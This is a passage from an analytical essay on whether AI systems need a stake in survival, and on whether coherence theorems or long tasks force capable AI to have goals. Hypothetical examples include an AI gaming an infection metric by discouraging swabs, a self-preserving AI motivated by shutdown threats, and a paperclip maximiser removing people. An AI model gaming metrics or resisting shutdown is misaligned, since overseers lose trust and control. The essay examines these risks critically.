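Froese and Ziemke turned the same ideas into two principles for engineers. The first, constitutive autonomy, requires an artificial system to generate its own identity as a system. The second, adaptivity, requires it to actively regulate its interactions with the world in relation to limits on its own viability. They say explicitly that adding a "value system" to an ordinary robot is not enough. One of their examples is a robot designed by Domenico Parisi, with one input that stands for hunger and another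 for thirst. The inputs change what the robot does, but Froese and Ziemke think that saying it wants to drink is at best a metaphor. In their view, a number labelled "thirst" is no more meaningful to the robot than the facts and rules that Dreyfus criticised.

They also concede in a footnote that it does not follow by logical necessity that a meaningful perspective rests on precarious metabolism. They say readers should judge the claim by how coherent it makes the wider theory. That is a respectable way to defend a theory of meaning, but it is a weak basis for predicting what machines will be unable to do.

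### From autopoiesis to general intelligence

Jaeger makes that prediction anyway. His argument runs through the following steps.

1. Organisms continually produce and maintain themselves, and they die if they stop. (Empirical.)
2. A system that maintains itself in this way has a goal of its own, which is to go on existing. (Definitional, since it depends on what counts as a goal.)
3. To stay alive in changing surroundings, an organism must start actions that suit them, and it does this with internal models, however simple, of what its actions will lead to. (Empirical, with "model" taken very broadly.)
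4. Natural agency is the pursuit of goals that arise in this way, so a system with no drive to preserve itself has no natural agency. (Definitional.)
5. General intelligence includes setting one's own goals, so it requires natural agency. (Definitional.)
6. Current AI systems do not produce or maintain themselves, and nobody is close to building one that does. (Empirical.)
7. Therefore current AI systems lack general intelligence, and AI of this kind will not acquire it any time soon.

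The three empirical premises are hardly controversial. A data centre doesn't make its own chips, and people supply its power and spare parts. The connection between life and intelligence comes entirely from the definitions, so someone who defines general competence by performance can accept all three premises and reject the conclusion.

The fourth premise also makes a substantive assumption, that self-maintenance is the only possible source of goals that belong to a system. Jaeger defends this in his interview with Brain Inspired, where he argues that nothing is good or bad for a thing that doesn't have to work to stay in existence. He concludes that companies that replace their staff with AI will discover that it has no judgment, and will keep a human to take the blame when things go wrong. But keeping a human for that purpose wouldn't show that the AI lacks judgment, because a company might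 need someone to take responsibility even if the AI's decisions were better.

Jaeger doesn't rule out artificial autopoiesis. Computer scientists have known since John von Neumann's work on cellular automata that simple rules on a grid can produce patterns that copy themselves, and later researchers have written programs that rewrite their own rules. Jaeger accepts that software can imitate self-production, but he denies that the imitation would have everything that matters, partly because of how cells are built. A computer keeps its software separate from its hardware, so the same program can run on many machines. In a cell, genes carry the code for enzymes, and those enzymes read the genes. The enzymes work only once they have folded into shape, which depends on chemical conditions that the whole cell maintains, so the cell has no separate program that could run elsewhere.

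*Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* (Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands, 2026) makes a related distinction using the Watt governor, a device that regulates a steam engine. A computer can model the governor, but the governor itself computes nothing. Being able to model something on a computer doesn't make it a computer. By the same reasoning, a perfect simulation of a cell need not be alive, just as a simulated stomach digests no food. But a simulated pocket calculator does add. When a hospital asks why infections have doubled, it wants an answer, which is the kind of thing a simulation can provide.

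### Machines with something at stake

Several researchers agree that caring matters but doubt that it requires metabolism. In 2022 Thomas Doctor, the biologist Michael Levin and colleagues drew on Buddhist ideas to propose that care is what drives intelligence. They define care roughly as concern for relieving stress, where stress is the gap between how things are and how they would be if a system's goals were met. On their view, neither what a being is made of nor whether it evolved or was built determines whether it can care. They agree with Jaeger that caring and intelligence are linked, but not that caring requires cells.

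The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio stayed closer to biology in a 2019 proposal for robots that practise homeostasis, which means keeping their own bodily condition within survivable limits. They wanted to build the robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that they could register damage throughout their bodies, though the robots wouldn't have to make their own skin. Man and Damasio expected such robots to have something like feelings to guide them and to cope better in unfamiliar surroundings.

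In *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, Guckelsberger and Salge propose empowerment as a candidate for a value that nobody has to write in from outside. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it will later sense. The empowerment of a state is the maximum of I(*A*; *S′*) over all ways of choosing actions, where *A* is the action, *S′* is what the agent senses afterwards, and I is the mutual information between them in bits. If each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can reach.

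A robot on a tiled floor can sense which tile it is on, and at each step it can stay put or move one tile in any of four directions. In the middle of the room it can reach five tiles, so its empowerment over one step is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner, two of its moves run into walls, which leaves three tiles and about 1.6 bits. If it has broken down, every command leads to the same result, and its empowerment is log₂ 1, or zero. A robot that maximises empowerment will therefore tend to avoid breaking down, although nobody has programmed it to treat breaking down as bad.

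The empowerment measure depends on the robot's own body and situation, unlike Parisi's thirst input, but an engineer still decided that the robot should maximise it. Guckelsberger and Salge also keep an enactivist condition, arguing that empowerment lets an agent bring forth a meaningful world when it is grounded in a precarious existence.

In *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani, Damasio and colleagues (2025) try to state that condition in reinforcement learning terms. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent that reaches a terminal state starts again, so failure is never final. They propose agents that are part of their environment, so that it can damage their sensors and limbs. These agents also drift toward terminal states unless they spend energy to stay away, and they can't restart after reaching one. Such an agent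 would need a drive to keep itself intact. It would also benefit from seeking empowerment, because having more control now makes it easier to meet needs it can't yet foresee.

They also suggest that care for others may emerge as a way of extending this striving beyond the agent's own death. This is much more speculative. An agent that wants control over its future can also get it at other people's expense, and AI-risk theorists would want to avoid building a machine that preserves itself and seeks control. Christov-Moore and colleagues point to biological evolution as evidence and leave simulations for later work.

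Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, are more cautious about how far existing methods have come. Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning. He and Rafiee separate two questions that enactivists often treat as one: whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour, and whether the standard it uses is its own. A thermostat-like controller measures its distance from a target that somebody else chose. A reinforcement learner goes further by learning whether a whole course of action was worthwhile given where it led, but a designer still defines the reward. Rafiee and Sutton rank large language models lower, as imitators of human text that can't judge their own output without outside signals. That description leaves out the reinforcement learning that developers now add to such models.

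### Does competence need the stake?

All these proposals face the same objection. Precariousness may well explain how norms first arose, yet be unnecessary for doing things well. Similarly, birds evolved wings under pressure to survive, but an aeroplane can fly without any concern for its own survival.

Two robots could have the same program, body and history. The first loses its memory for good if its battery runs flat, but engineers have secretly made a backup of the second. Until a battery runs flat, the robots behave identically, so they are equally competent. The fact that the first robot can die adds nothing to its performance beyond what its battery sensor and program contribute. Jaeger could reply that organisms don't run fixed programs, and that by building their own parts they can change in ways no designer laid down. That may be an advantage, but it comes from the ability to rebuild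 oneself, and a self-rebuilding machine would keep it even if engineers guaranteed its survival.

Enactivists have a better answer, based on how the need to survive corrects behaviour. Suppose a hospital tells an AI to reduce the number of positive laboratory tests. The AI can succeed by persuading staff to send fewer swabs. A starving animal can't save itself by changing how it registers hunger, because it still needs food. Anything that kills an organism counts as a failure, even if nobody anticipated it, whereas an assigned goal covers only what somebody managed to specify. If this is right, it explains why a system might learn less from an assigned goal than an animal learns from hunger.

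The need to survive corrects an organism's mistakes only if they affect its survival. An AI with its own existence at stake would have good reason to learn about its power supply but none to learn about catheters. The hospital could give it a reason by threatening to switch it off if infections rose. But the hospital would have to measure infections to carry out the threat, so the AI could still keep the recorded number down by discouraging swabs, as before, and its own survival would now be an added motive to do so.

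Nurses care about their patients even though they don't die when their patients do. Human concern therefore reaches far beyond metabolism, and enactivists need to explain how. Weber and Varela say that an animal with a nervous system inherits the autonomy and sense-making of its cells through the organisation of that nervous system, and refer readers elsewhere for the details. One natural answer is that habits, skills and social roles are precarious too, since they fade unless people keep them up. For example, a nurse who stopped caring about patients would in time stop being a nurse in any serious sense.

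That makes the account more plausible as an account of people, but it also makes machines harder to exclude. Rafiee and Sutton ask what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent, and list battery state, hardware integrity and learned competence as candidates. If a nurse can have a stake in remaining a good nurse, anyone who wants to exclude machines has to explain why a system that must keep practising to retain its skills could not have a stake in retaining them, even if its power supply never fails.

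## Do coherence theorems show that capable systems must have goals?

The most mathematical argument on the AI-risk side starts from the fact that a system with inconsistent preferences can give up things it values and get nothing in return. A very capable system presumably wouldn't do that, so its preferences would be consistent. A system that acts on consistent preferences looks a lot like one pursuing a goal. The mathematics dates from the 1940s, when John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly which preferences can be represented on a single scale of value.

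### Four axioms and a theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome is a lottery with only one entry. X ≽ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y means that it likes X strictly more. The expression *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z stands for a lottery that gives X with probability *p* and Z otherwise. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists the four axioms:

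- Completeness: for all X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z ≻ *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z, for any Z and any *p* strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third thing into both options doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities *p* and *q*, strictly between 0 and 1, such that *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z ≻ Y ≻ *q*X + (1 − *q*)Z. The agent will risk the worst outcome for a good enough chance of the best, but not for a poor one.

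An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function *u* gives each outcome a number such that X ≽ Y exactly when the expected utility of X is at least that of Y. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities: EU(X) = *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*x*ₙ).

Suppose a patient would rather recover fully than live with a bad hip, and would rather live with the bad hip than die in surgery. Give recovery a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0. If he is indifferent between keeping the hip and having an operation with a 98% chance of recovery and a 2% chance of death, then the bad hip has a utility of 0.98. If a better surgeon offers a 99% chance of recovery, the operation has an expected utility of 0.99, so the patient should accept. If his preferences obey the axioms, numbers like these will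 fit all his other choices too. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) points out that the scale is arbitrary, since doubling every utility or adding a million to each leaves the choices unchanged.

The theorem doesn't mention anything bad happening to an agent that violates the axioms. For that, writers on AI risk turn to money pumps.

### Money pumps

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 unit of money each time to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and 10 units. A trader offers it C for A, so it pays and has 9 units left. The trader then offers B for C, and the agent pays again. Finally, the trader offers A for B, and the agent pays a third time. The agent now has A again, but only 7 units. The trader can repeat these trades until the agent's money runs out.

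Each trade made sense given the agent's preferences, but over the whole series it lost 3 units and gained nothing. Decision theorists call this a dominated strategy because another available option, here refusing to trade, would have been better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses such cases to defend the axioms as requirements of rationality, and claims to have compelling arguments for all of them except continuity.

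Yudkowsky's example for independence comes from a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most people also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair preceded by a coin toss that leaves the player with nothing half the time. No utility function fits both preferences. If $0 has a utility of 0, preferring the certain million requires *u*($1m) > 0.9 × *u*($5m). Preferring the 45% chance requires 0.45 × *u*($5m) > 0.5 × *u*($1m). Doubling both sides gives 0.9 × *u*($5m) > *u*($1m), which contradicts the first inequality.

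Yudkowsky then turns the puzzle into a money pump. A switch selects either the certain million or the gamble on five million, and starts on the certain million. A coin toss will first decide whether the player gets anything at all. Before the toss, the player pays a penny to move the switch to the gamble. If the toss goes well, the player now faces a choice between a certain million and a 90% chance of five million, and pays another penny to move the switch back. Whichever way the coin lands, the player would have done better to leave the switch alone.

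A player who plans ahead could pay the first penny and then refuse to touch the switch again. Philosophers call this resolute choice. Gustafsson devotes a chapter to arguing against it, but *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 LessWrong post, argues that agents can drop independence without becoming exploitable.

### From money pumps to advanced AI

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro brought this reasoning into the debate about AI. In his AGI-08 talk *The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), he argues that any agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility or be open to exploitation, by which he means losing resources "with no compensating benefit, according to its own values". He assumes that AIs would therefore try to rewrite their goals as utility functions. The critique *AI prediction case study 5* objects that this doesn't follow from the theorem, because an agent may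 be open to exploitation without being driven to do anything about it. Omohundro himself accepts that real agents can only be approximately rational.

Yudkowsky makes a more modest claim, about how an advanced AI would look to people. Perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, even for a machine. But if an AI is far more intelligent than people are, they won't be able to detect its remaining inconsistencies, so they may as well think of it as consistent.

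He also shows how someone can act on a scale of value without having one in mind. Robert, a hospital administrator, has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. For $1 million he can buy a liver that will save one child. For $100,000 he can buy a dialysis machine that will save three people. If he buys the liver and turns down the machine, he saves two fewer people and spends $900,000 more. If he never misses an improvement like this, he will act as if he had put a price on a life, even if the idea horrifies him. There will be some amount, perhaps $500,000, such that he accepts every option that costs less per life and refuses every option that costs more. (This ignores options too big for what is left of his budget.)

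The argument about AI then goes as follows.

1. An agent that doesn't act as if it maximises expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. A sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So a sufficiently advanced AI will act as if it maximises expected utility.
4. An agent that acts as if it maximises expected utility is pursuing a goal.
5. So a sufficiently advanced AI will pursue a goal.

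Critics have challenged all of its premises. The best-known challenge is to the claim that maximising expected utility amounts to pursuing a goal.

### Everything maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that this claim is empty because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Grace (2021) sets out his objection and then replies to it in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*.

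Let *h*\* be the complete history of the world as it actually turns out, including everything the agent does. Define a utility function over histories by *u*(*h*) = 1 if *h* = *h*\*, and *u*(*h*) = 0 otherwise. Whatever the agent did, it achieved the highest possible utility. If chance affects what happens, a similar function rewards the agent for taking whichever action it would in fact take in each situation. By this standard, a robot that lies on the floor twitching is a perfect maximiser, and so is the rock from *The Road to Wanting*. Nobody thinks that a twitching robot has the kind of goal that makes AI dangerous, so maximising some utility function can't be enough to make an AI dangerous.

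The same trick works for the victim of the money pump. Perhaps the agent wanted not only A but also to trade A for C, C for B and B for A, at a cost of 3 units. Grace points out that people do this all the time. A traveller pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home, ending up where she started with less money. The airline hasn't exploited her, because she wanted to see Paris.

A money pump works only if having A at the start and having A at the end count as the same outcome, apart from the lost money. That is a reasonable assumption about almost any agent that someone would want to build. But it is an assumption about what the agent cares about, so the argument already assumes that the agent cares about something, which is what it was supposed to show.

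Some of Shah's readers replied that his utility function is a cheat, because it hides all its complexity in the phrase "whatever the agent does". Suppose the robot twitches left or right at random, a thousand times. Using the function to predict the robot would require a list of all thousand twitches, plus a model of the world and a procedure for choosing the best action, so the list alone would be shorter. By contrast, a list of a good chess program's moves in every position would be impossibly long, while "It is trying to win", together with the rules of chess, helps to predict its play even in positions that nobody has seen before. On this view, a system has a goal if the simplest or most practical way to predict it is to treat it as pursuing one.

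This is a sensible account of what separates a chess program from a twitching robot, and it fits the behaviourist sense of wanting. But the most practical way to predict something depends partly on who is predicting it. Someone who knows nothing about computers may predict her laptop best by supposing that it is trying to annoy her. More importantly, the reply doesn't restore the original argument. It explains which maximisers have goals, but the theorem doesn't show that a capable AI would be one of them.

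### A pressure toward consistency

Grace replies differently, arguing that although Shah showed that consistency doesn't logically rule out any behaviour, people worried about AI want to know which behaviours are likely. Grace adds that an agent that seems consistent from the outside may have internal conflicts, which can lead it to change.

Her example is a couple sitting in a parked car because they enjoy each other's company. In another parked car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The two cars behave identically, but the second is much more likely to drive off eventually.

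She also imagines an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for something no better than the $5 membership. By Shah's construction, the program might have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it wants its owner to have a good membership and plenty of money, and is weighing the two inconsistently, then it has a reason to change how it weighs them. Its developers have a similar reason, and rival programs that waste less money may replace it.

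Grace thinks this pressure would usually make a system more goal-directed. A creature that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls will probably settle on a fixed value of around twelve, and is unlikely to develop an unrelated desire instead. A system that stops undoing its own work also gets more done, as a company does when it stops switching between chief executives with opposite plans.

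This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that Shah's construction makes consistency irrelevant. It doesn't show how strong the pressure is, as Grace acknowledges. Humans still make Allais's inconsistent choices after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists conditions an agent would have to meet before it reformed itself. Roughly, it must be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough for the problem to be worth fixing, want to fix it, and be able to change its own preferences. An agent in a money pump might even conclude that losing money must be good because every trade that led to the loss was good.

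Capable organisations also survive some inconsistency. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet noticed that majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a hospital has three directors. One ranks a new scanner first, a new ward second and more nurses third. Another ranks the ward first, then nurses, then the scanner. The third ranks nurses first, then the scanner, then the ward. Two of the three prefer the scanner to the ward, two prefer the ward to more nurses, and two prefer more nurses to the scanner. In theory, a supplier could sell this board the same scanner again and again. But boards set agendas, remember past decisions and don't reopen every question each time a supplier makes an offer. Avoiding actual losses is much easier than having preferences that no imaginable trader could exploit.

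It is also unclear what Grace's "inside" consists of. In the comments on Grace's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo compares utility to the health points of characters in computer games. A character dies when its points run out, and one could prove theorems about why more points are better. Real people also die if they take too much damage, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver by maximising its health points would learn nothing about how livers work. Daniel Kokotajlo replies that a proof that doctors should use something like health points to decide whom to treat first would be a major advance, even if it left "damage" undefined.

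Both are right about different uses of a utility function. It may be a good summary of how an agent trades one thing off against another, but it doesn't tell us what inside a machine would count as a preference. Grace admits that this isn't entirely clear to her either. Her reply still requires some answer to that question, because the pressure she describes depends on what a system really prefers and not only on how it behaves.

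### Preferences with gaps

Thornley rejects the claim that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. He disputes the requirement that the agent's preferences be complete. This requirement is substantive, even though an agent that has to choose will always choose something, because there are two different ways of preferring neither of two options.

If someone is indifferent between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to one will make her prefer it. But suppose she has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. She may well still have none if a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with even one such gap violates completeness, and so does not count as maximising expected utility.

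A gap in her preferences seems to let a trader exploit her. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. She prefers A to A−, but has no preference between B and either of them. She starts with A. The trader offers her B for it, and she may well accept. He then offers her A− for B, and she may accept again. If she does, she has lost a dollar and gained nothing in return.

However, her preferences did not require her to make these trades. Thornley proposes a policy that protects her, under which she never chooses an option strictly worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up A, she will refuse A− and keep the album.

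Thornley also shows that the policy never makes her act against her preferences, provided her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what trades are coming and she can reason backward from the last one. Suppose she has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. If she prefers A to B, the policy forbids B, so she must take C. That would go against her preferences only if she preferred B to C. But then she would also prefer A to C, so she would have foreseen that both remaining options were worse than A and kept A. If she doesn't know what trades are coming, she might lose out, but Thornley says we can then blame her ignorance, not her preferences.

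Following this policy is not the same as preferring the album to the egg, because she might have taken the egg if she had never owned the dollar. What she will accept depends on what she has already turned down, so a utility function over the things she ends up with cannot capture her policy. A utility function over whole histories could, but Shah showed that such a function can capture any behavior.

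Thornley also reviewed the results that writers on AI safety cite as "coherence theorems", and found none showing that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they place no limits on preferences. Yudkowsky considers the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem to be the real argument for expected utility. It connects dominated strategies to expected utility, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

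One commenter responded by proving that if an agent has a price for every possible swap between states of the world, and nobody can money-pump it, then its preferences don't run in circles. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that preferences can avoid circles without being transitive. For example, someone who can't taste a single grain of sugar may be indifferent between neighboring cups in a long row of coffees, each with one more grain than the one before, and still prefer the first cup to the final one. The commenter also conceded that the proof assumes completeness, since an agent with a price for every swap has already compared everything.

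Thornley's argument refutes the claim that mathematics alone forces a capable agent to rank everything it values on one scale. It is weaker against the claim that capable systems will have goals. The woman with the album still wants her dollar and will go to some trouble to keep it. An AI with gaps in its preferences could likewise pursue some outcomes very persistently without ranking others.

### "Whatever things you care about"

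Even if Thornley is wrong and every axiom can be defended, the argument still applies only to an agent that already wants something. Grace's version opens with the words "Whatever things you care about". Yudkowsky writes that the money pump imposes consistency on "whatever preferences are there", and says explicitly that he has not proved Robert must want to save lives. The pump works only on an agent that would rather keep its money, so nobody can exploit a rock, which has no preferences.

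In the comments on her post, Shah and Grace largely agree about this. Grace distinguishes weakly having goals, or having some drive toward something at least some of the time, from strongly having them, or pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. The pressure toward consistency can move a system from weakly having goals to strongly having them. Shah accepts this, but thinks the case for AI risk is less convincing at the step before it, from being intelligent to having any goals at all. He found it plausible that a superintelligent expert system, a program that applies a large store of specialist knowledge, might not care about anything. Rob Bensinger, another commenter, suggested that Shah could avoid misunderstandings by retitling his objection "Coherence arguments require that the system care about something".

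An enactivist could adopt that title unchanged. Weber and Varela wanted to explain how anything comes to matter to a bacterium at all. The coherence argument addresses only the further question of whether the bacterium then trades sugar against safety at a consistent rate.

The argument also applies equally to a system's own concerns and to goals that someone has assigned to it. Suppose the AI investigating infections on the hospital ward has instructions both to find the cause and to avoid wasting the nurses' time. If it weighs these inconsistently, it may order fifty swabs on Monday, cancel them on Tuesday and order them again on Wednesday. The hospital would want to fix this whether or not the infections mattered to the AI. Jaeger could therefore accept everything Grace says about consistency and still deny that the AI has any concerns of its own.

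An AI that only returned the hospital records most relevant to each question might have no trade-offs to make. Its answers could be excellent, and no trader could exploit it through a series of trades, because it wouldn't be trying to keep or gain anything. The coherence argument doesn't show that such a system would have to start wanting something as its answers improved. Yudkowsky and Soares give a different argument for that, based on what it takes to solve problems that nobody can solve in a single step.

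## Does solving long, difficult problems require wanting things?

By 2023, language models could write essays and code without seeming to want anything, and some people asked when AI-risk theorists would admit they had been wrong to expect agents. Soares replied that these models were also bad at long, difficult work, such as novel engineering projects, and that he considered this more or less the same fact as their apparent lack of wants. He expected AI to behave more as though it wanted things as it improved at long tasks, and it has since improved at them. His argument has five steps.

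1. Long, difficult tasks in the real world involve obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. A system that changes its target whenever it meets an obstacle won't reliably reach the target it started with.
3. So a system that reliably completes such tasks must keep returning to one target and finding new ways to reach it.
4. Bringing about the same outcome despite many obstacles is wanting it, in the behaviourist sense.
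5. So a system that reliably completes such tasks wants something, in the behaviourist sense.

The fourth step is a definition, and the others are hard to deny. Soares also claims, with less argument, that the system need not want what its developers trained it to achieve. For example, a nurse who wants a promotion may track down an infection as persistently as one who wants the patients to recover.

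In the third chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare a driver who has memorised a list of turns with one who has learned the street map. Both arrive on an ordinary day, but if roadworks close a street, only the second driver can work out another route. To do that, she has to predict where each turn would lead and search for a series of turns that ends at her destination. This is consequentialist planning, which means choosing actions by predicting and ranking their outcomes.

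The AI investigating infections on the hospital ward would need to plan in the same way. Suppose it asks for swabs from the sink drain, and the laboratory loses them. If it treated each setback as a new project, it might spend weeks improving how the laboratory tracks samples. To find the cause of the infections, it has to treat the lost swabs as a detour and return to the investigation.

In a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Richard Ngo suggested that an AI, such as one that proves mathematical theorems, might understand the world better than people do and still be much less of an agent. Yudkowsky granted that a system might prove theorems using a huge store of shallow patterns and a good search procedure, without having goals in the outside world. He thought science was different, because a scientist has to devise experiments that can distinguish between hypotheses. Someone deciding which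 drain to swab on the ward also has to choose an action for what it will reveal.

Yudkowsky also argued that this kind of planning is part of the work itself, regardless of what does the work. He imagined a mindless time machine that always emits whatever output will lead to the most paperclips. It would steer the world toward paperclips as surely as any clever planner, and it would get rid of people who stood in the way if that led to more paperclips.

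### A system that answers equally well for any goal

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who helped develop the training of language models on human feedback, thinks Soares overstates the connection. A system that is good at answering "Which action would achieve the most X?" might be just as good at answering the same question about Y. In that case, it may want neither X nor Y, and may simply be good at working out which actions lead to which results.

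The hospital could test this by asking the AI how to find the cause of the infections and then how to halve the laundry bill. If the AI wanted to stop infections, it might recommend washing the sheets more often even when asked how to cut the bill. If it were only good at working out consequences, it would answer each question as asked.

Another reader similarly argued that one can devise plans for destroying the world without wanting to destroy it. One of Soares's defenders replied that this changed the subject. The original question was whether a system can do a task without wanting anything at all, and the reader had addressed only whether it can do the task without wanting one particular thing. A locksmith who explains how burglars open a window doesn't want to burgle the house, but she does want to answer the question. This reply is fair, and it probably defends Soares's claim as literally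 stated. But a desire to answer one question is limited and can end once the question is answered. The defender thought that a system able to answer enough hard and varied questions would probably have other goals too, but that prediction needs a separate argument.

Christiano also objects that Soares's definition of wanting is too weak to support the conclusion about risk. A language model connected to the right tools already meets the definition, since it will pursue whatever goal its instructions specify and suggest ways around obstacles. But its users can change that goal by typing new instructions, whereas warnings about AI depend on goals that people cannot easily detect, test or change. Christiano thinks Soares uses "want" in the weak sense when he argues that long tasks require wanting, and in a stronger sense when he concludes that AI is dangerous.

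Another participant proposed keeping the issues apart. On this approach, the first thing to settle is whether systems that complete long tasks want things, and only then whether people will be able to see and control what they want. This is clearer, but it leaves the planning argument with a smaller role. A system could be very good at long tasks and want only what its users tell it to. (Christiano does expect more powerful systems to be more likely to want things. He puts this down to training that rewards them in many different settings, and not to long tasks in particular.)

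In *Computers Don't Want*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow makes a similar complaint about the book. He reads its third chapter as arguing only that people can reason about an AI as though it had desires, and says that the later chapters treat the desires as real. Fortnow thinks of a computer as a Turing machine, which follows simple instructions for reading and writing symbols. Simple instructions can have results that nobody can foresee. By Rice's theorem, no general method can tell from a program's code whether its output has any given interesting property. But Fortnow argues that failing to understand a program gives us no evidence that it has desires, and that treating programs as agents "substitutes metaphor for mechanism".

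Fortnow's readers answered that brains may also be following simple rules, and that a system can follow instructions at one level of description and pursue goals at another. They are right about wanting in the behaviourist sense, since a chess program only follows instructions and still counts as trying to win. Fortnow has a stronger case when he objects to the step from that assumption to an AI that acts in its own interest. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry blames this step on the word "goal", which people use both for the lasting drives of evolved creatures and for the narrow targets that programmers set. He points out that a language model does nothing unless someone asks it something.

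### Plans that are too big to write down

If an AI can answer questions without wanting much, people might get the benefits of planning without building an agent. They would ask the AI for a complete plan, read it and carry it out themselves. Soares thinks this fails for most hard problems because the complete plan would be too big.

Suppose the ward investigation takes twelve tests, and each can come out in ten ways. A plan that covers every possibility needs instructions for a trillion (10¹²) different sequences of results. It would be even harder to plan for results that force an investigator to rethink the whole problem, such as the discovery that the laboratory has switched to a more sensitive test. The AI would have to do that rethinking in advance for every possible surprise, although only a few will happen.

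A plan of manageable length must include steps such as "look at the results and work out what they mean", which only a reasoner can carry out. Soares describes a reasoner as a way of compressing a plan. He points out that even in chess, no adviser could write down all your moves before the game, because they depend on what your opponent does.

Some of his readers debated whether a superhuman adviser could write a book that would let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen. The more hopeful ones imagined a book of new concepts that made good moves easier to see. But the beginner would still have to decide which concept applied in each position, so the book would only shift some of the reasoning to the beginner.

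AI researchers were already arguing about plan size in the 1980s, when they debated "universal plans", tables listing the right action for every situation a robot could meet. A robot with 40 on/off sensors can find itself in 2⁴⁰ situations, or about a trillion. Defenders replied that real situations have a lot of structure, so a robot would not need a separate entry for each. Agre (1988), in a doctoral thesis on everyday activity, objected to organising action around program-like plans at all. He thought that people mostly get along by improvising, and that treating surprises as a side issue had led to "grossly impractical technical proposals".

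Agre wanted to give plans a smaller role, while Soares concludes that the planner has to keep planning throughout the task. Neither conclusion explains why improvising should involve a goal. The LessWrong user dxu offers a reason in *dxu's shortform*. As tasks get longer, the possible routes multiply, and it becomes very hard to say anything useful about which steps to take, though it stays easy to say where they should lead. "Find out why infections have doubled" takes six words, but a rulebook that produced the same behaviour would be enormously long. Yudkowsky made the same point when he asked Ngo why a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer.

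Soares lists four things that might happen if someone asks an AI for a complete plan to solve a very hard problem. It may find no plan. It may run out of memory and time. It may produce a plan to build another AI and let that one reason as events unfold. Or it may ask for each new observation and reply with one action at a time, often actions that people can't understand. In the first two cases the AI is useless, and in the other two an AI is steering events, so he thinks that calling the original AI an adviser makes it no safer. He allows that some problems may be easier, and that enough rapid trial and error might cure cancer, for example.

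### Asking again at every step

Some of Soares's critics would accept an AI that suggests one action at a time. Each morning, the hospital could give the AI the results so far and ask what to do next. The AI would deal with each surprise after it happened, so nobody would need a plan with a trillion branches. The AI wouldn't have to remember the previous day. The staff would keep the investigation focused on the infections by asking about them again each morning.

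One critic described how developers might train such a system. Suppose they want an AI that can pursue an objective over six months. Every hour, a person looks at what the AI has done and rates how promising it seems for the objective. The AI never receives a reward for the result at six months, so it has less reason to develop a lasting desire for that result. It might come to want high ratings instead. The critic conceded that this system might perform worse than one trained on final results, but thought it unclear how much worse.

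Soares can reply that an AI whose hourly suggestions really do lead through six months of trouble must be choosing them for their eventual results. That is true, but it may be doing so just because someone asked it to, as in Christiano's example. In the exchange with Ngo, Yudkowsky considered a planner that only solves hypothetical problems and agreed that it might be somewhat less dangerous than an agent. He still thought it dangerous, because it would become an agent if someone gave it the real situation as its next hypothetical and carried out its answers.

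A theorem about general agents describes almost exactly the system Christiano had in mind. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment. They treat an agent as a rule, π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ; *ψ*), that takes the history so far *h*ₜ and a goal *ψ* and returns the next action *a*ₜ. The rule receives the goal again at every step, just as the hospital repeats its question every morning.

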